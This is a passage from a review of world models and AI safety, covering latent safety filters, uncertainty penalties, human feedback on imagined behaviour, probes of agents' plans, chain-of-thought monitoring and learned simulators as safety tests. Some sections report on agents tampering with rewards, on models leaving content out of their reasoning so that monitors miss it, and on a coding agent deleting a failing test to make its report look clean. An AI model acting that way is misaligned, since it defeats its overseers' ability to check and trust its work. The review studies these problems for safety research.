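In a simulated driving task simple enough to solve exactly, the filter kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting points where safety was possible. A filter that used the car's true position did so for 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated a position as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. This error is cautious, but a model that had never seen a particular hazard could treat an unrecoverable position as safe.

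In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The table compares the filter with SQRL, an earlier method that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Each row covers 50 runs.

| Controller | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, 10% threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
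| With SQRL, 5% threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL filter made the arm useless and improved safety only a little. The latent filter did better, with accidents falling from 18 to 10 in 50 runs, although part of that drop could be due to chance.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, this policy usually spilled them. Over 15 runs, the filter reduced the number with any spill by 63.6%, from 11 to 4. Most of the remaining spills were under 5% of the bag, compared with about 85% in many of the unfiltered runs. The same filter stopped a human operator from yanking the bag upwards but allowed a lift from the open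 end.

The training data included 150 demonstrations of spilling. Spilling sweets does little harm, but nobody could collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring someone. Even if V were computed perfectly, the assurance it offered would still depend on the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses situations that the data do not cover, where the world model may predict a safe outcome without good reason. This filter measures the model's uncertainty about the result of an action and treats the result as a failure if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Because V accounts for future states, the filter also steers away from states that lead to these unfamiliar situations.

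### Penalties on uncertain predictions

A planner can also use uncertainty as a penalty. Engineers train several copies of a world model from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are sparse. The planner then minimises

cost = distance from the goal + λ × disagreement

so it gives up some predicted progress to stay where the copies agree. MOPO, a method from 2020, made this approach standard for agents that learn from recorded data. It is meant to prevent model exploitation.

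A standard JEPA returns a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. In *VJEPA*, Yongchao Huang (2026) proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state and can also take in constraints. The only experiment uses a small, noisy linear system, so it provides little evidence about safety.

Using the penalty to keep an agent safe assumes that uncertain places are dangerous. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this assumption with a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measures distances with a 32-beam laser scanner (lidar), and a collision ends the episode. The planner compares 50 action sequences, each ten steps long.

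Wang first tested whether planning with a more accurate model is safer. The four world models in the table learned from the same 200 episodes, and each then controlled the robot for 200 test episodes without a risk penalty.

| World model | Prediction error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state-space model | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.90 | 38% |
| Physics equations with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
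| Fully learned, without physics | 1.47 | 14% |

The least accurate model did about as well as the most accurate, and the ensemble did worst despite its fairly low error. Wang found the three single models statistically equivalent in reward, to within 1 point. That margin is loose for a safety claim because a collision in place of a success lowers reward by 10 points, so the test could miss a difference of up to 10 collisions per 100 episodes. More directly, increasing the training data for the fully learned model from 25 to 400 episodes reduced its error from 3.42 to 1.01 but reduced collisions only from 16% to 14%.

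Wang attributes much of the error to things the robot cannot observe, which affect every candidate plan in a similar way and so can leave the ranking of the plans intact. This explanation is incomplete, because Wang also attributes wrong rankings to the same hidden variables. When Wang trained a model specifically to rank plans, the action it ranked first still differed from the best one 94% of the time.

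The main experiment kept the model and planner fixed and changed only the risk penalty. The last column shows how well each signal separates collisions from safe states, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Penalty based on | Collisions at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictions | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Feedback model trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
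| Time until an obstacle is too close | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Penalising disagreement appears to have made the robot less safe, but Wang reports no significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%. The firmer conclusion is that the penalty didn't help.

This happened because a model can predict a crash with certainty. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06, because the model predicts an obstacle's path well once the robot has detected it. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little training data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps where the model's predictions were good.

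The feedback model is a small network that estimates the chance that an action will cause a collision on the next step. It learned from about 50,000 examples labelled with their actual outcomes. Adding it nearly halved the collision rate without changing the world model. However, the paper lists the network's inputs as the robot's own position, motion and proposed action, and does not explain how the network could use these to predict collisions with obstacles whose positions change every episode.

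The distance penalty worked best, unsurprisingly, since a collision is by definition a distance of almost zero. The penalty also used the obstacles' measured positions, so it did not depend on the world model to predict them.

Wang recommends testing any risk signal against real outcomes before relying on it. Wang also limits the finding to settings where the agent cannot see everything and a small change in action can cause a disaster; uncertainty penalties work better in smoother, fully visible tasks. The danger lies in using uncertainty as the only measure of risk, so the result does not count against the uncertainty-aware filter, which has a separate classifier for known failures and uses uncertainty only to catch unfamiliar ones.

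### Learning from judgments of imagined behaviour

All these methods need somebody to say what counts as a failure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns this by failing, so a self-driving car would have to leave the road to learn not to. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which a person judges imagined failures instead. ReQueST trains a world model on recorded behaviour and uses it to generate imagined episodes. The person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and a planner then uses both models.

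ReQueST searches for four kinds of episode: those the reward model is most uncertain about, those it scores highest, those it scores lowest, and those least like earlier ones. The high-scoring episodes matter most for alignment because they may reveal a flaw in the reward model that a planner would exploit, which a person can then correct before the agent acts. Byrnes's frozen classifier doesn't include a step for finding and correcting such flaws.

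In a simple navigation task, ReQueST trained a reward model to recognise every unsafe state without the agent entering one, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real episodes failed 75% of the time. The task favoured ReQueST because training started far from the trap and testing started near it. The labels also came from programs that were always correct, rather than from people.

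In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with human contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. They then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how good every moment was.

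The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Counting the contractors' falls, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the standard learner, depending on the size of the arena.

The contractors gave careful feedback, but it described the wrong objective. They sketched higher rewards the closer the agent came to an apple, so the best policy under those rewards would be to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues realised this and added a hand-written bonus for eating the apple.

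A second arena tested reward tampering. The distance between two red blocks determined the reward signal, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart. The standard learner did this and barely collected any apples. ReQueST's agent mostly left the blocks alone and did the task, because the contractors had been told to mark closeness to a red block as bad.

### Asking people why

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, changed both how the clips were made and what people were asked about them. ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip for their car-racing game. The researchers instead had a person drive inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The person then compared pairs of clips from these drives and said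 whether each clip was safe.

These safety answers change what the reward model learns. It estimates the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards it assigns to the clips. If both clips are safe and the person prefers A, training aims for P = 0.75, which requires a reward gap of about 1.1. If only B is unsafe, training aims for P = 1, which no finite gap achieves, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a car far off the road.

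After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It also drove more slowly and covered less track. The method still worked when 60% of the answers comparing two safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. One person provided the main set of labels, and each result is based on ten test drives.

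The car still did fairly well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of only the grass or only the road, but did much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green, which in ordinary driving is indistinguishable from learning to reward staying on the road.

### Limits people can recognise and intentions they cannot check

People can recognise collisions, falls and spills on sight. Engineers can write limits against some of these failures as formulas, such as a minimum distance. The Skittles experiment shows that they don't need a formula for the rest, because a classifier can learn a limit from labelled images. Some of LeCun's simpler guardrails, such as not swinging a knife near people, therefore look achievable.

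Many intentions can't be judged reliably from video. A household might want its robot not to manipulate anyone, but a video of someone being manipulated can look the same as a video of someone taking good advice. People could not label such clips reliably, so neither a cost limit nor a filter based on their labels could enforce the household's rule.

Feedback on imagined behaviour can catch somewhat more problems. A person who saw an imagined clip of Byrnes's robot putting patients on a morphine drip would mark it unsafe, so ReQueST could correct a reward model that scored the scene highly. This works only if the search finds the scene and the world model depicts it accurately. It would not help with the thief who puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, because the imagined video would look fine.

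The red-block arena comes closest to testing an intention, that the agent should earn its reward by doing the task. But Rahtz and colleagues already knew how the agent could tamper, and they turned the intention into a rule to keep away from two objects. They warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise.

When an agent fails to stay within measurable limits, that is stronger evidence about whether it will do what people want than when it succeeds. If it keeps hitting obstacles it was trained to avoid, it is unlikely to respect subtler preferences. Avoiding them shows that it can obey a limit someone specified, but it might do so while pursuing a goal nobody wanted.

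Staying within a limit is also weaker evidence that the limit works when the agent isn't searching for a way around it. Nakamura and colleagues added their filter to controllers that had not been trained against it. A planner that learned which actions the filter blocks could search for states where the learned V is too high, just as the planners on the Wall task found actions whose effects the model mispredicted. SafeDreamer's planner does search against its own cost predictions, but it can correct them by learning from collisions in the simulator, which isn't an option when the harm must not happen even once.

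## Experiments on reading a system's predictions and plans

People often can't tell what a robot intends from its behaviour, but they might be able to read its plan before it acts. An agent that plans with an explicit world model seems well suited to this, because engineers can save its planner's actions, predicted states and scores. For plan B in the block example, the record would be "right, right, up", the positions (2, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 2), and a cost of 1. Anyone who knew that a glass stood at (3, 0) could predict the accident from this record.

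In a real model, each predicted state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and somebody has to work out what they mean. Researchers have tried this on game-playing agents, JEPAs and video models, mostly using probing and intervention.

### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents which way a box will move. They run it in thousands of situations, record its activity g each time, and label each recording with what the box went on to do. A linear probe learns a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score:

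score_k = w_k · g

Researchers keep probes this simple so that the probe itself can't compute much. They often train a second probe on the network's raw input for comparison. If the first probe does much better, the network has probably computed the fact.

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. A latent state can record a block's colour even if no decision depends on colour. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity and observe the behaviour. One simple method is to add the probe's weights for answer k to the activity, which raises the probe's score for k. If the network relies on this information, it should start to act as if k were true.

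### Plans inside agents with no explicit model

The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, an agent that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without an explicit world model or search procedure. It solves more puzzles when it has to wait a few steps before its first move, which is consistent with using the time to plan.

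*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for the agent's plan inside its network. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. From those numbers, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The probes had only 160 weights each and far outperformed probes that read the board itself.

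The answers, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait.

They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activity to encode "never" along the short route and to point towards the long one. Across 200 levels, edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way 99% of the time, compared with 28% for random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, last-layer edits made it push a box the long way 81% of the time, compared with 4% for random edits. Editing box routes in the first layer worked less well, succeeding 56% of the time, compared with 32% for random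 edits.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read a DRC network's plan without probes. Of the network's 96 internal channels, 59 mark planned moves. For instance, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the stored contents of those 59 channels lowered the network's solve rate by 58%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11%.

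They also worked out part of how the network builds a plan. Certain weights extend a route by one square in its direction. These weights therefore encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a world model. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and delete its last steps, which lets another route replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The main findings held in four other networks, but 21 channels remained hard to interpret.

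An agent can therefore have a readable plan without an explicit world model, much as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest. But plans in Sokoban are unusually easy to read, because the rules are simple, the network's layout matches the board, and the researchers could guess what to look for. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in another kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. A household robot's plans could involve almost anything, and nobody has a complete list of what to look for in them.

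### What MuZero's model represents

MuZero has an explicit model and search, so engineers can print out every move it considered. But the states in that printout need not be interpretable as physical states, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero along with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the game. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the pictures of familiar positions were accurate. In the Atari games they were worse, with blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and no ball in Breakout. The latent state may still have recorded the ball's position, because a ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the decoder's training score.

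The pictures got worse as MuZero predicted further ahead. The model was unrolled only five steps during training, and its Atari predictions became much less accurate beyond that. The board game pictures deteriorated less but were blurry after 20 steps.

Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The decoded images were clear for legal positions but blurred for impossible ones, such as a stone on top of another stone. The search often continued past the end of the game, yet its estimate of who had won stayed accurate for about ten more steps. An overseer could therefore treat blur as a sign that the model is predicting unfamiliar positions, but the scores used to choose moves can be accurate even when the decoded image makes no sense.

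These results come from a version of MuZero that was trained with a decoder. The decoder made little overall difference to how well MuZero played, but training with it favored latent states that kept visual information, so the latent states of an ordinary MuZero may be harder to read.

An overseer would also want to know what the agent expected from the plans it rejected. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model is least reliable on those plans. The study compared predicted and real rewards for every short action sequence in three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The errors were small for sequences MuZero was likely to choose and grew as the sequences became less likely.

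They then ran the search without the policy network that normally suggests moves and without the learned value estimates. This worked to some degree on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. With the policy's suggestions restored, the search stayed closer to actions that the model could predict. MuZero's choice of move therefore depends partly on the policy network, which the search tree doesn't explain. If an overseer asks why MuZero didn't do something very different, the tree may contain only a poor prediction of that alternative, or no branch for it.

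### Reading JEPAs and video models

A JEPA has no decoder, so it produces no picture of the future, which makes its predictions hard to interpret. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this difficulty a structural consequence of the design. Video-generative simulators produce a picture, but a viewer can't query it. Only six of the 163 implementation papers that Wang, Deng and colleagues audited describe a system that lets a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the system runs.

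One way to read a JEPA's latent states is to freeze the trained model and train a decoder on them. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) did this with LeWorldModel, and the decoder's pictures of the two-room task became steadily more accurate as the decoder trained. *H-JEPA* (2026) fits a decoder and a set of probes to each level of a hierarchical JEPA.

The planner never uses such a decoder, so a clear picture can mislead. If a glass stood on the table in every training image, the decoder could learn to draw it whether or not the latent state represented it. Reading a state that the encoder computed from a real frame also differs from reading one that the model predicted, and a plan consists of predicted states. *H-JEPA* fits its probes to encoded frames, whereas Huang applied probes to the predictor's output, though only in a small linear system.

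Whether a latent state holds information about actions depends on what the model had to predict in training. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that training a model to predict the next latent state does not guarantee that the state holds this information. Suppose one push moves a block left and another moves it right, but the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state. The predictor can then be perfect, because its target is the same after either push, but no probe could recover which way the block went.

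The remedy is to train a second network to predict the action from the states before and after it. If the pushes are −1 and +1 and equally common, the network's best guess from the merged states is 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. The encoder can reduce that error only by giving the two outcomes different latent states. Training on this error therefore makes the latent states carry information about actions without reconstructing any pixels.

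Reconstruction can still help with other information. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that an encoder trained only to reconstruct its input produced latent states that were hard to predict. An encoder trained only on how the input changes over time could discard everything except the predictable part. An encoder trained on both objectives, with 100-number latent states, reconstructed nearly as well as the first, and its error in predicting the next state was almost 50 times lower. Such a model might suit an overseer, who needs a state that a planner can roll forward and a person can view.

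High probe scores are weak evidence that an agent will plan well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T, a block-pushing task. Probes that read the physical state scored 0.89 or 0.90 on all four working versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93% under the same test conditions. The probes did identify a fifth version that had collapsed during training, so they can detect a broken model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) suggests that they miss subtler faults because a latent state can hold the right information without arranging it in a way that helps a search.

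A probe can also succeed without using the next latent state. If the recorded robot usually pushes right several times in a row, a probe can guess the next action from the previous ones. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) checks for this by training one probe on the history alone and another on the history plus the next latent state. Only the second probe's improvement over the first can be credited to the next state.

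*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies theoretically when a linear probe can exactly recover the real variables of a world from a JEPA's latent states. Its positive result offers some reassurance, but it assumes that the variables are independent and normally distributed. Many facts that matter for safety, such as whether a child is in the room, don't fit these assumptions because they are yes-or-no facts tied to many others.

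Intervention is less common here than in the Sokoban work. Joseph and colleagues applied linear probes to the video encoder VideoMAE and found a part of the network whose combined activity encodes the direction of motion. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on this by altering such activity while the encoder runs. VideoMAE does not control an agent, so these experiments can test how a network represents motion but not how it plans.

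### Language models that reason in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can be read without a probe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), whose many authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that it gives developers an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The monitor that reads the text is often another language model. The paper acknowledges that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

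Later work at OpenAI supported the basic idea. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor detected more when it could read a strong agent's chain of thought, and that this access also made extra computing time more useful to the monitor. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by UK AISI on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

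Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

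OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to ordinary progress in AI. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

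### Replaying a plan or reading the reasons

An explicit planner's record is more closely tied to its behaviour than a chain of thought is. A language model can leave the decisive step out of its text, but a run-time planner acts on the action sequence it scored best, so that sequence is in the record. Engineers can also change the sequence and run it through the model again. In the block example, plans B and D end in the same place and the cost function scores them equally, but only B hits the glass. Running both through the model would show, before anything broke, that the cost function does not account for the glass. Dreamer's policy acts without searching, so it leaves no such record.

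A replayed plan shows what the model predicts, which may be wrong. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, the predicted futures of the failing plans looked realistic, so a person who watched a decoded version would probably have approved the plans. Reading a plan can therefore reveal harm that the model predicts, but it is a poor way to catch harm caused by the model's errors.

Words can convey reasons and unexpected facts. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test so that its report looks clean, the text gives a monitor both the action and its purpose. A rollout contains only states and a score, which is enough when the cost function is a formula that people can read. If a learned critic supplies the score, as in the brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes, the rollout shows how attractive the plan was but not why. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so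 one trained to detect broken glass would not reveal that the plan shuts a cat in the oven.

Probes could also become less trustworthy if they are used to steer an agent. If engineers added a probe's reading to the planner's cost function, the search would favour plans for which the probe gives wrong readings. A probe could also go out of date as the encoder kept learning.

The two bodies of evidence also differ in scale. The findings on chains of thought come from some of the most capable models, including models that often consider whether somebody is testing them, while those on plans and latent states come from much smaller networks, on puzzle boards, simple video games and simulated blocks. These smaller agents had no notion of an overseer, so they had no reason to hide a plan. A planner as capable as today's language models might use concepts for which people have no labels, and its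 rollouts might be too long for anyone to check.

A fairer comparison would give a planner and a language-model agent the same tasks, some with a harmful shortcut, and count how many shortcuts a monitor catches from each agent's record at the same false-alarm rate. None of these studies included such a test.

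## Tests of learned simulators as safety checks

A tester can let an agent act inside a simulator and watch what happens, instead of reading the agent's plan. Engineers have long done this with hand-built simulators. With a learned simulator, they don't have to model every object by hand, and they can show the agent scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. The agent being tested does not need its own world model. Most of the robots in these tests run a policy that turns camera images and written instructions directly into actions, and the software agents are language models.

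### Gemini robots in generated video

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built a test of this kind from Veo 2, a text-to-video model. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate the frames that would follow from an image of the scene and a sequence of robot poses. During a test, the policy uses the generated frames to choose its next movements, and the model generates new frames from those movements. This continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

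The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The trials covered eight versions of the policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

To create unfamiliar scenes, the team gave an image-editing model a photograph from the overhead camera and a description of the change they wanted. A second version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props to check the predictions.

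For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more and a new object most, and the real trials largely matched this ranking. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but this figure comes from only a handful of conditions. The videos also suggested why new objects lowered performance. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

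The team also measured the size of ranking errors. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the simulator ranks the second above the first. The first two policies each get a penalty of 0.1, the real difference between them, and the third gets none. The score is the average penalty, here about 0.07. The simulator scored 0.06 when ranking the four kinds of edit, so its ranking mistakes involved small differences.

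For the safety tests, the team generated scenes containing a hazard and an ambiguous request. They kept only scenes where nobody could tell from the request and the first image alone whether the robot would act safely. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props.

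These examples show that a learned simulator can reveal hazards before anyone stages them. But the team reports no rates for the safety tests, so it is unclear how many unsafe behaviours the simulator missed, or how many of those it showed would not occur on a real robot. They also found that the simulator modelled contact between small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

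### Agreement about success and disagreement about failure

Several later simulators have matched real success rates even more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. That simulator replayed the actions each policy had chosen, so the policies never had to react to a generated image. *ProWorld* (2026) let policies react to generated images and reports a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

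A simulator can correctly predict how often a policy succeeds and still be wrong about how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators for this problem. Its main experiment used 20 two-armed tasks and five policies, with a conventional physics simulator as the reference. The best learned simulator had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference on success rates, but only 0.05 on the stage at which policies failed. Two runs of the reference simulator had correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 on the same measures, so chance variation explains little of the shortfall.

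Part of the difference between 0.60 and the higher figures is probably because Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation within each task and then averaged the results. If researchers pool all the tasks instead, a simulator can get a high correlation just by reflecting which tasks are hard, even if its scores don't separate good policies from bad ones.

When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed to place a block in 16%. In one learned simulator, these rates were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would try to improve placing when grasping was the more common failure.

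Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start failing. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which the reference success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Of the seven simulators, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across all the pairs, 95% of the predictions understated the change. Some understatement was likely because the researchers had picked pairs with large changes, but safety testers are looking for such sudden drops.

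Many simulators also turn failures into successes. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they really were. The Veo simulator erred in the other direction, so testers have to measure each system's bias separately.

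Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain how this bias can arise. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can predict every recorded outcome correctly without learning what a different action would have done. As a remedy, they take a successful demonstration and change the robot's actions partway through, for instance by loosening its grip. They carry out the altered actions, record whether the task still succeeds, and train the model on the results.

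On one group of simulated tasks, the original model gave a success score above 0.5 to 79% of action sequences that failed. After the extra training, this fell to 30%, but the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed plans would fail. At these rates, the original model would pass 79 of the failing plans and about 626 of the good ones, so 11% of the plans it passed would fail, slightly more than the 10% expected with no check. The retrained model would pass 30 failing plans and 558 good ones, a failure rate of 5%, but it would also reject 342 good plans.

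The improvement did not carry over to every task. On a group of longer tasks, both models marked almost everything as a failure, so their predictions looked cautious but did not separate good plans from bad ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) also trained on altered actions and reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

### Realistic video and rare hazards

General video models still make many physical mistakes. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined videos from five leading models and found at least one visible error of contact, force, timing or causality in 83% of third-person videos and 94% of first-person ones. *Principia* (2026) tested six generators. All scored around 0.8 on visual quality, but none scored above 0.45 on its measure of physical consistency. Larger versions of two model families did worse than smaller ones on at least one physical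 phenomenon. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) paper warns that realistic video does not guarantee a reliable simulator.

Only some of these errors are decision-critical. A shadow that falls the wrong way is probably harmless, but a cup that sticks to a gripper can make a failure look like a success. Measures of video quality do not separate the two kinds of error. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with people's ratings of how well generated videos matched real robot runs. A measure of background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the ratings, because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background. Sharper images had better ratings, partly because the raters also gave points for visual quality.

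Automated judges add another source of error. In *Principia*, the best vision-language model distinguished physically consistent videos from faulty ones only 67% of the time.

Developers of self-driving cars are also building learned simulators. The Gemini Robotics Team cite GAIA-3, from the driving company Wayve, as a similar use of edited scenes in safety testing. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a hybrid called OmniDreams, which generates what a car's sensors would detect while a separate simulator handles traffic and physics. If a pedestrian vanished from the generated picture, the traffic simulator should still register a collision with them. All the success and failure rates above come from robots handling objects, so they are little evidence about driving.

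Rare accidents are especially hard to count in a learned simulator. Suppose a robot would injure someone in 10 of 10,000 runs. If the simulator shows 8 of those 10 accidents as safe and wrongly shows an accident in 1% of the safe runs, it will show about 102 accidents, roughly ten times the true number, and only 2 of them will be real. The tester could still learn something by watching the 102 videos and staging the plausible ones with props, as the Gemini Robotics Team did, but couldn't find the other 8 accidents by watching the videos that look safe.

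### Prediction and assurance

In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), Jie Zou, who works on AI safety at the University of York, defines safety assurance as developing justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended setting. Assurance requires stated assumptions, limits on the conditions of use, and evidence about what happens when those assumptions fail. A world model can predict well without representing any of these explicitly.

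Zou also draws on the difference between correlation and intervention. A model trained on driving records may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know what would happen to a particular car if visibility got worse. The records may not answer that question, because they partly reflect drivers' caution. Drivers slow down in fog, and some do not drive at all.

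A model that takes actions as input can answer some questions about interventions, because it predicts the result of an action the tester chooses. But Xu and colleagues' explanation shows that it can fail even at this if it has seen only one action in each situation. Changing the scene is another kind of intervention. When the bottle was turned, most of the simulators got even the direction of the effect wrong.

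Zou's argument is conceptual and includes no new data, but it helps define what the Veo results could support. They are evidence for choosing between versions of a policy in scenes like those tested. A claim that the robot is safe around people would also need a list of the conditions it will meet, evidence that the simulator is accurate in each, and a way for the robot to detect when it is outside them.

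### Forecasting a command before it runs

Software agents can also do damage that is hard to undo, for example by deleting files or publishing private data. A predictive guardrail tries to prevent this. When the agent proposes a command, a text world model predicts what the computer would do, and a check then uses the prediction to allow or block the command. Bengio's Scientist AI would be a similar guardrail, but it would estimate the probability of harm rather than simulate the computer's output.

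*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) gives the example of a clean-up script that deletes the contents of a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The world model simulates the script with the setting present, as it would be on a typical build server. On the real machine the setting is missing, so the script deletes system files.

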